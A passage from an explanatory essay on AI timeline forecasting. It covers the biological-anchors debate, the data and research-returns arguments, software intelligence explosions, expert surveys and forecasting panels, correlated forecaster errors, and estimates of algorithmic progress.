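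Cotra accounted for better methods by assuming that they halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption on the period from 2006 to 2021, over which it cuts the requirement by a factor of roughly 50. The methods of 2006 could then have matched any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. He considered this absurd, because the old methods would have stopped improving long before that point as compute increased.

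One reader of the essay tried a similar comparison for chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old program, it could have won on less than a thousandth. That makes hardware look more important, but software looks more important when starting from 2015, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the 2015 standard. A single rate of efficiency improvement can describe refinements of a method, but not a new method that reaches a level the old one can't reach with any amount of hardware.

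Yudkowsky also thought that a requirement based on current methods would usually turn out too high, because researchers keep discovering better methods and rarely forget what they have learned. He suggested that anyone who insists on biological anchors should at least treat them as two ends of a scale, with the computation used by evolution at one end and the computation in a single brain at the other. Around 1960, people with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution to get a mind. By 2020 they had gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections that reduce its error. On his reading of Cotra's figures, this had moved the requirement ten orders of magnitude closer to the single brain, and he expected further discoveries to move it closer still.

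Yudkowsky's imagined opponent asks how he can know that biological estimates are too high if they contain no information about AGI. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair and separates two claims. The first is that biological estimates are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. The second is that his own understanding of AI leads him to expect it sooner. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and he spends most of his essay arguing for the first.

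Yudkowsky declined to give a median year for the arrival of AGI because he thought that putting numbers on his intuitions would make them worse. He once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though *Biological Anchors* says he was not entirely serious. He expected people to get about two years of useful warning, if that. He noted that some people still thought the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon were fifty years away shortly before these inventions appeared.

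### Replies to Yudkowsky

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that Cotra never assumed that AI would come from current methods. She estimated when one very expensive method would become affordable. By then somebody might use it, or might already have found a cheaper one. An undiscovered method would make AI arrive sooner, so the estimate would still hold as a soft upper limit. Cotra herself saw errors in both directions and treated her result as a rough central estimate.

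This defence works only if the expensive route can lead to transformative AI. Yudkowsky doubted it, suspecting that a network with GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even if scaled up to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably be enough, given plenty of compute and decades of further innovation. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky's view. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the scaling laws have mostly held. This isn't a clean test, because developers have also changed how they train models and increased inference compute.

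The two also disagreed about how soon a new approach would take over. Yudkowsky was confident that if AGI arrived as late as 2040, it would come by a route nobody knew in 2021. Karnofsky replied that deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade and that neural networks had been a serious contender for much longer. He added that AI research may have changed direction more often before 2012 because less was working.

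Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about how Cotra's forecast compared with earlier ones. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", the writer Charles Platt's half-joking observation that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of 2050, fits that pattern exactly. But Karnofsky pointed out that people who used the same report had reached medians anywhere from under 15 years to his own 40. He also thought the comparison with Moravec was favorable. Someone who expects transformative AI around 2060 would judge Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 far better than the usual view of the time, which was that the subject could be ignored.

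Even so, a forecast may land near the right date for the wrong reason. In Karnofsky's view, Moravec's answer had aged well, but no one in 2021 could say whether matching the brain's computing power had anything to do with it.

Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 and found no paradigm change of the kind he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. The nearest candidate came around 2024, when developers began giving models much more inference compute and time horizons started to grow faster. Alexander didn't think this was big enough to count. Cotra's model went wrong mainly because ordinary software progress was much faster than she had assumed.

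Alexander gave Yudkowsky credit for a different argument. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce AGI, many talented people would spend the intervening decades looking for a better method, and they would probably find one. So either deep learning would succeed early or another method would replace it, and both possibilities favoured a date before 2050. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding early, although AGI has not arrived and the question isn't settled.

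Yudkowsky's original claim also didn't require a revolution. He wrote that even an advance within deep learning would make Cotra's numbers obsolete if it more than halved the compute needed for a given capability every two years. His example was the mixture of experts, a design that combines several smaller networks, though he did not expect much from it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 now uses such a design, and Epoch AI thinks that the compute requirement has been falling several-fold a year. By that lower standard, he was right that Cotra's rate would not last. But she could have corrected the rate, which was an input, without abandoning her method.

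### Waiting for data

The argument for data is that the missing ingredient in AI is material to learn from. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) based this argument on speech recognition and machine translation. Its title plays on an essay by physicist Eugene Wigner about how well simple formulas explain nature. In Pereira's announcement of the article (2009), the three Google researchers urged their colleagues to stop acting as if their goal were to produce elegant theories, and instead to accept complexity and rely on data.

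When Halevy and colleagues wrote their article, language models consisted mostly of an enormous table of short word sequences and their probabilities, and contained no grammar. If "strong tea" appears thousands of times in the text used to build the table and "powerful tea" hardly ever, a translation program that consults the table will choose "strong tea". The table is useless when built from little text, because most sequences never turn up, but Halevy and colleagues observed that memorising is a good policy when there is enough text. Anderson (2015), in *Creating a Data-Driven Organization*, quotes their statement that "simple models and a lot of data" beat more elaborate models that have less.

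In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross asked why computer vision took almost half a century to solve when two founders of AI had expected in 1967 to solve it in a summer. He reviewed when the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years had happened, and suggested that a lack of high-quality datasets had delayed many of them. He even proposed that datasets, more than algorithms, might limit the development of human-level AI.

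If a breakthrough comes when the method is decades old but the dataset is new, the dataset was probably what researchers had lacked. In a commentary also called *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Quanto (2016) quotes the practical lesson that building datasets and research communities around them could be "essential to extending the present AI summer".

Image recognition fits the pattern well. The basic ideas behind AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, were decades old. It learned from about a million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection that dated from around 2011.

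But the age of a method depends on where one starts counting. Neural networks were already old in 2012, but workable ways of training networks with many layers had existed for only a few years. A dataset usually has a clear release date, but an algorithm is often a long series of fixes to an early idea that didn't work. Counting from the early idea makes the algorithm seem usable earlier than it was.

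The comparison also leaves out computing power. Epoch AI has used the same delay between a method's invention and its success to argue that researchers were waiting for faster machines. If the data and the machines both arrived shortly before the breakthrough, we can't tell from the timing alone which one mattered. Their effects are also hard to separate because learning from a bigger dataset takes more computation.

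Starting from famous successes has another problem. People tend to collect a dataset when they think somebody will soon be able to use it, so a new dataset before a breakthrough may mean the methods were nearly ready. Wissner-Gross's claim would be much better supported if most large, clean datasets led to breakthroughs within a few years and breakthroughs rarely happened without such a dataset. A list of celebrated advances can't establish either, because it leaves out the datasets that led nowhere.

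The years after AlexNet partly test whether AI can progress without more data. Google's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2017) noted that chips became faster and models bigger in the five years after AlexNet, while the largest training set for images stayed the same size. Even a much larger network with 101 layers was trained on the same million photographs. Progress continued, and the 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition dates from these years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured it by retraining six leading models until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, as Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Better methods must account for the gain, since the benchmark stayed the same.

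So advances can come without new data, though these researchers might have gone further with more photographs. Google suspected as much and was building image collections 300 times the size of ImageNet to test the idea. Language models may differ, since Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of their recent software progress.

### Research effort and its returns

Algorithms and datasets come from people's work, so a forecaster can treat software progress as a product of research without knowing what the next discovery will be. The argument for a software intelligence explosion relies on this approach. In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve the software they run on, which makes them better or more numerous researchers.

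Whether this process speeds up depends on the returns to software research, usually written *r*. Epoch AI defines it by what happens when cumulative research effort doubles, meaning all the work that anyone has done on the problem so far. If compute efficiency also doubles, r is 1. If efficiency quadruples, r is 2. In general

A₂ / A₁ = (R₂ / R₁)^r

where A is the accumulated efficiency gain and R is cumulative effort.

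While people do the research, even a high r doesn't make progress accelerate by itself. A team of constant size that has done ten years of work needs ten more years to double its total, and then twenty to double it again. The field has offset this by adding researchers, but better software doesn't increase the number of people available to do the research.

More efficient software could create more AI researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the amount they do each month is proportional to software efficiency. Suppose also that the first doubling of cumulative research effort takes 12 months, and that each doubling makes software 2^r times as efficient. The second doubling requires twice as much work, but the AI systems now work 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the first. The same ratio applies to every later doubling.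 The table shows how long each doubling takes for several values of r, with research speed updated only at the end of each doubling to keep the sums simple.

| r | First doubling of effort | Second | Third | Fourth | Efficiency gain after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4x |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16x |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months | 28x |
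| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 256x |

When r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the process slows down. When r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is steady. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. At r = 2, doubling times would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall or some resource would have to run out.

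Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee sudden progress. If the first doubling takes 12 months, four doublings take a little over three years when r is 1.2, compared with four years when r is 1. An explosion within months would require r to be well above 1 or the first doubling to take much less than 12 months. Davidson's example of 100 million AI researchers shows how the first doubling might be short, but not whether the next would be shorter.

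The calculation also assumes that doubling AI labour doubles useful research, which ignores the bottlenecks in Davidson's model. And A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of copies they can run depends on how efficiently each one runs. Better training may produce more capable AI researchers instead of more of them, and there is no agreed way to convert a gain in ability into an equivalent number of researchers.

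To estimate r from the past, analysts divide the rate at which efficiency doubled by the rate at which cumulative effort doubled. If efficiency grew 3x a year, it doubled about 1.6 times a year. Using hypothetical figures for effort, r would be 1.6 if cumulative effort doubled once a year and 0.8 if it doubled twice a year. A twofold error in measuring effort can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Effort is hard to measure because it includes the work of people with very different abilities in companies that publish little.

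Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out that these estimates are based on software progress of 3x a year, which may be too low. At 10x a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay, efficiency doubles 3.3 times a year, and the estimates rise by a factor of about 2.1 if nothing else changes. That would lift many of them above 1. The essay describes the effect as several-fold, which is more than this change alone produces. It also says that progress may have been slower in the earlier years on which the estimates are based.

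To the extent that the measured gains are scale-dependent, an opposite correction applies, because the usual method overstates researchers' contribution and r is lower than it looks. Epoch AI's essay leaves the net effect open but leans against an explosion, giving about a 15% chance of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year. That figure is one writer's judgement rather than a result of the formula.

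### From explanation to forecast

None of these arguments is enough by itself to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky comes closest to saying that the date can't be predicted, but his argument still affects what a forecaster should believe.

Suppose that AI went through two big changes of method in its first sixty years, from hand-written search programs to statistical learning and then to deep learning. One change every thirty years would imply roughly a 50% chance of another within the next twenty. But two events are very weak evidence of a rate. They could easily have happened if the true average were one change every fifteen years, which would make the chance 74%, or one every hundred, which would make it 18%. The rate also doesn't measure how much a new method would reduce the compute requirement. These uncertainties justify a wider distribution around the compute models'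 forecasts, with somewhat more of the extra probability on early dates, because people adopt a new method when it needs less compute.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics thought that more uncertainty should also move his forecast later, towards Cotra's. He replied that, by this reasoning, a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now should be humbler than Cotra's because it is far more spread out. Yet hardly anybody would call that forecast humble, since it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years.

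If Wissner-Gross's claim is even partly true, progress should come soonest in tasks for which someone has just assembled good examples or can easily generate them, and later in work that leaves few records. A forecaster could check this task by task over a few years. The claim is much harder to apply to human-level AI as a whole, because nobody can say what the missing dataset would contain or recognise when it was complete.

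Given the returns parameter r and the length of the first doubling, a forecaster can work out how quickly software would improve once AI systems do the research. The result is the same whether they take over in 2028 or in 2045, so the forecaster needs another source for the starting date, such as a compute model or expert opinion.

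## Forecasting from expert opinion

A forecaster who asks experts for a date doesn't have to estimate how much computation a mind needs or the returns to research. Experts can also allow for obstacles that trend lines don't reflect, such as a law being drafted or a promising method that has stopped working in their own laboratory. Model builders rely on this kind of judgement too, as Cotra did when she chose the weights for her anchors.

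Asking many people should also cancel some of their mistakes. Suppose each person's date is typically 20 years off, too early in some cases and too late in others. If the mistakes are unrelated, the average of n answers is typically off by

20 / √n years

which is two years for a hundred people. For the 1,580 researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey it would be six months. Even if each of them were typically a century off, their average would miss by only two and a half years. Nobody thinks a survey can date human-level AI that precisely, so the mistakes can't be unrelated.

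It is also unclear who counts as an expert. AI researchers know the technology, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concedes that they may lack skill in forecasting and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Some organisers therefore recruit people with good records of predicting political and economic events, who often know much less about AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

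For an early survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts and received 170 answers. The median respondent gave HLMI, on Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition, a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. Others specialised in building general intelligence, and people who choose that field may be inclined to expect early success.

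AI Impacts had less choice over who counted as an expert in its 2016 survey, because it wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied (21%). Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

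Two other teams ran surveys before AI Impacts repeated its own. In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. They therefore expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%, which helps explain why a slightly stricter definition can move a forecast by decades.

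*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz et al., 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines will be able to do all, or almost all, of the tasks that people can do now. Researchers contacted for the first time gave much the same answers as the 2016 sample. Opinion stayed stable from 2016 until 2022.

| AI Impacts survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
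|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. Between those last two surveys, ChatGPT was released and thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

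The newest results, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, are older than their publication date suggests, and no respondent had seen any model released in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% of recipients replied. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it found names.

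A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts looked for signs of this in its 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups it could identify, such as researchers from a particular region, but it doesn't rule out that, within every group, people who find AI exciting or alarming were more likely to reply.

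### How the questions shape the answers

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and the other half how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group gave the same chance within 34 years.

AI Impacts had found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that asking about a point 50 years away makes the event seem distant. The wording changed the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13-year change in opinion between 2022 and 2023. The change in opinion was still real, since even the 34-year answer was earlier than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

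The order of the questions may account for part of the 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in 2047, and the automation of all occupations, in 2116. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. It then told respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job will probably give a later date than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only in the HLMI question.

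*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, offers two further guesses. Respondents may have imagined a world where people keep certain jobs, such as the priesthood, even though machines could do them better. Or they may not have thought very hard. Both are plausible, though AI Impacts told respondents to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself.

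AI Impacts tried a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it, then projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years. The same survey therefore yielded 17, 19, 34 or 93 years, depending on what AI Impacts asked and how.

Analysing the answers also takes judgement. Each respondent gives only three points, and Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must choose how to fit a curve through each person's points and how to combine the curves. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

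The method used to combine forecasts can change the result by decades. In an invented example, two researchers each assume that AGI's chance of arriving stays the same from year to year. One gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and the other gives it a 50% chance within 100 years. Averaging those two dates gives 55 years. Averaging their probabilities for each date gives a 50% chance after only 26 years, because the first researcher puts the chance of arrival by then at over 80%. The headline date from AI Impacts comes from averaging probabilities, so it may not match what a typical respondent believes.

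### Tournaments, panels and forecasting platforms

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting political events, argued their cases to one another. According to 80,000 Hours, the 33 superforecasters who answered a question about AGI gave a median 25% chance that it would arrive by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out.

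The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel about AGI, using an unusually precise definition. The system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

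The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The often-quoted expert date of 2050 for AGI is a median that assumes the panel agrees this century, which has an 80% chance of happening. The experts' overall probability for 2050 is therefore about 40%, or half of 80%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This correction is rough because the medians of two separate questions don't have to fit together exactly.

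Asking what panelists will agree on gives the question a clear answer, but it has caused confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the panel had actually been asked what share of panelists would later say that the rapid scenario had come true. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 23% to that question and 0% if asked for the probability of rapid progress.

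LEAP's shorter-range questions help show where people disagree about AGI. The panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Experts thus expect this milestone about twenty years before AGI. A reader who thinks 2050 is far too late for AGI may agree with the experts about how fast AI will improve on benchmarks, and disagree only about how far such a model is from doing everyone's office work.

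Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later. Nearly 2,000 forecasters have answered its question about AGI, and in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. To count as AGI, a system must meet four conditions, which include skill with robots. 80,000 Hours thinks this definition is too strict, since a system could do most remote office work and still fail the robotics condition. It also thinks the definition is too lax, since a system could meet all four conditions without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

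### Whether the groups are converging

80,000 Hours compared AGI forecasts from five groups: the heads of AI companies, published researchers, Metaculus forecasters, the XPT superforecasters, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI. It concluded that every group had moved its forecasts earlier in recent years. The median Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to seven years away in early 2026. Company leaders were talking about two to five years. Samotsvety's forecast moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 it gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030.

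The broad claim holds up well, though forecasts have not always moved in the same direction. Over the year to February 2026, Metaculus forecasters pushed back both their 25% and 50% dates by two years.

It is much harder to show that the groups have also moved closer together. The best evidence comes from LEAP, because the Forecasting Research Institute compared the same people's answers nine months apart. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. But the question was about AI's importance, not the date of AGI, and 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than a point.

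For dates, the spread in the most recent forecasts is still wide.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | not reported | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, supposing they ever do this century |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | not reported | 2047 | The same |
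| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Four conditions, including robotics |

Metaculus forecasters and LEAP experts differ by 17 years on when AGI will arrive, or by about 24 after correcting for the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Different definitions explain some of this gap but can't easily explain all of it, since only the Metaculus question requires robotics.

Other groups are even further apart. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is too small to carry much weight, but these researchers have plainly not converged on a date for AGI, since they disagree about whether it already exists. The AI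 Futures Project, which builds forecasting models, published an update in November 2026 whose title puts an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

Some apparent convergence in expert forecasts comes from larger samples rather than closer agreement. On a graph in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the band around the combined forecast is visibly thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because nearly four times as many people took part. The band shows how precisely the survey measures average opinion. Individual answers were as scattered as before, with some respondents expecting HLMI within a few years and others putting it centuries away.

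### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the groups did agree. How much that would add depends on whether their mistakes are related. If n forecasters all have the same typical error σ, and p is the correlation between any two of their errors, then the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)p) / n

Independent forecasters would get the same result with a smaller number of people. Setting this variance equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

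m = n / (1 + (n − 1)p)

Five groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent opinions. The table shows how little extra forecasters help when their errors are correlated.

| Forecasters | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 17 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 20 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

However many people take part, the equivalent number of independent forecasters, m, can never exceed 1/p, where p is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,580 researchers are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. A forecaster who wants a better average should therefore look for people who make different mistakes, since adding more of the same kind of people helps almost not at all.

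Agreement among forecasters also doesn't show how large p is, because the spread of their answers reflects only the errors they don't share. If five forecasters are each typically 15 years off and p is 0.8, their answers will differ from one another by only about 7 years, but their average will still be about 14 years off. Five independent forecasters who are each typically 7 years off would show about the same spread, but their average would be only about 3 years off.

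Measuring p directly would require many long-range forecasts whose outcomes are known, but the revisions after ChatGPT give a hint. Researchers, Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety all moved their dates earlier. If their errors had been independent, about as many groups should have moved their dates later as earlier. A shared revision doesn't prove a shared error, because nobody knows the right date yet, but it is what one would expect if p were high.

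Forecasters can share errors because they read the same things. They follow the same benchmark results, essays and company announcements, and many have read Cotra's report or one of the AI Impacts surveys. If a popular benchmark overstates what AI can do, everyone who relies on it will predict dates that are too early by a similar amount, even if they never speak to each other.

Experts can also copy one another for good reasons. Suppose forecasters announce in turn whether AGI will come before or after 2040, when both seem equally likely at the start. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and each hears the earlier answers. If the first two say "before", the third should say "before" too, even with a clue that points to "after", because two clues outweigh one. Every later forecaster is in the same position, so a thousand forecasters would all agree on the strength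 of two clues, and they would be wrong one time in five. Economists call this an information cascade.

The AI Impacts survey partly avoids cascades because respondents answer privately, though they may well know the previous survey's results. A platform that shows newcomers its running forecast is more prone to them. Cascades can also reverse suddenly, because when everyone knows that the agreement rests on little evidence, one striking new fact can change everyone's mind at once. A sudden shared revision like that of 2023 is also consistent with this pattern.

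The choice of respondents introduces another kind of error. Gruetzemacher and colleagues handed out their survey at three conferences, and every forecast showed a statistically significant difference between conferences. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly earlier than those with one from North America, so the combined date depends partly on who publishes at which conferences.

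However, selection may bias different groups in opposite directions. Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI, and company leaders have money to raise, so both probably lean early. The AI Impacts sample under-represents staff at the leading companies, so it probably leans late if those staff share their employers' expectations. Opposite errors partly cancel, which lowers p. This is a good reason to consult several kinds of expert and report their answers separately. 80,000 Hours does roughly this, giving some weight to each group, and concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility and that experts disagree about it.

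Forecasters could also agree out of habit, as Platt's law implies. A date thirty years away is perhaps soon enough to be interesting and late enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. If the law held, the forecast date would become one year later every year. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date barely changed, so the distance to it shrank, as it should when forecasters learn nothing surprising. The law fits other forecasts better. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were about 28 years from their median date, and LEAP's experts were 24 years from theirs. Metaculus forecasters recently moved their date two years later in a single year, which is more than the law predicts.

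Language models are an extreme case of forecasters who agree without being independent, although the evidence concerns risk rather than dates. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used a question from AI Impacts to ask 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When AI Impacts asked researchers the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

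Kauk concludes that the 241 models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models were trained on much the same text, which includes published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like. Treating the models as separate experts would give the average a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is too narrow if their answers are not independent. Models released since March 2026 gave even more similar answers than older ones. Kauk allows that the newer models may have more information about their own abilities, but they may also just share more training data.

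A good argument for trusting the convergence of human experts is that forecasters who respond to the same strong evidence will also agree. Astronomers agree to the second about the next eclipse because they all use the same theory and observations, and that doesn't make their prediction less credible. By the formula, they count as little more than one opinion, even though their prediction is excellent. The effective number of opinions determines only how much better the average is than a single forecast, not how good the single forecast was.

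The value of agreement among experts depends on the evidence behind it, and the evidence behind the large revision of forecasts in 2023 is mixed. Researchers had just watched language models do things that many of them had expected to take years longer, which was a sound reason to revise. They had also just read open letters from famous colleagues, which could have started a cascade in which researchers adopted one another's views without new evidence.

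The detailed answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* provide a partial check. Anyone who learns that AI is progressing faster than expected should bring forward the dates for particular achievements as well as for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so a smaller shift is natural. But the HLMI forecast seems to have moved further even in proportion, since the expected time until HLMI fell by about a third.

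Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts has included in its surveys since 2016, later respondents gave 15 a later date than the 2016 sample had, but they gave HLMI an earlier one. They may have learned something about general ability, perhaps from chatbots that can attempt almost anything, that a list of separate tasks doesn't capture. But since most of the task forecasts moved in the opposite direction from the HLMI forecast, researchers are probably not basing their HLMI dates on those tasks.

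## How fast software improves compared with compute

Forecasters who project effective compute need a growth rate for software, and published estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year. Five years of growth at 3x a year would make a given amount of training compute about 240 times as effective, compared with 100,000 times at 10x a year.

Recent papers use very different figures within this range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, then rounds the result down to 10x a year for effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x for algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the whole range from 3x to 60x.

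### Early measurements

Katja Grace made one of the first broad comparisons of software and hardware progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered problems such as chess and factoring large numbers. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

Another team later tested this on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. According to Ho and colleagues, the team ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of software progress had improved performance roughly as much as two decades of hardware progress.

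Hernandez and Brown found that the compute neural networks needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy in image recognition fell 44-fold over seven years. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year, or a halving of the compute needed every 16 months. The estimate requires no statistical assumptions, but it applies to only one level of accuracy on one test.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how fast the compute requirement fell for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet. It halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84%, and every 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure would imply a 250,000-fold fall in one year, but few models had reached 88% by then, and a trend fitted to a handful of recent results is unreliable.

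Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one statistical model to results at all levels of accuracy. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Nine months corresponds to an improvement of about 2.5x a year.

### Following one capability level

Analysts of language models now use two methods, both using data on existing models instead of new experiments. Both methods require each model's release date, a measure of its capability and an estimate of its training compute.

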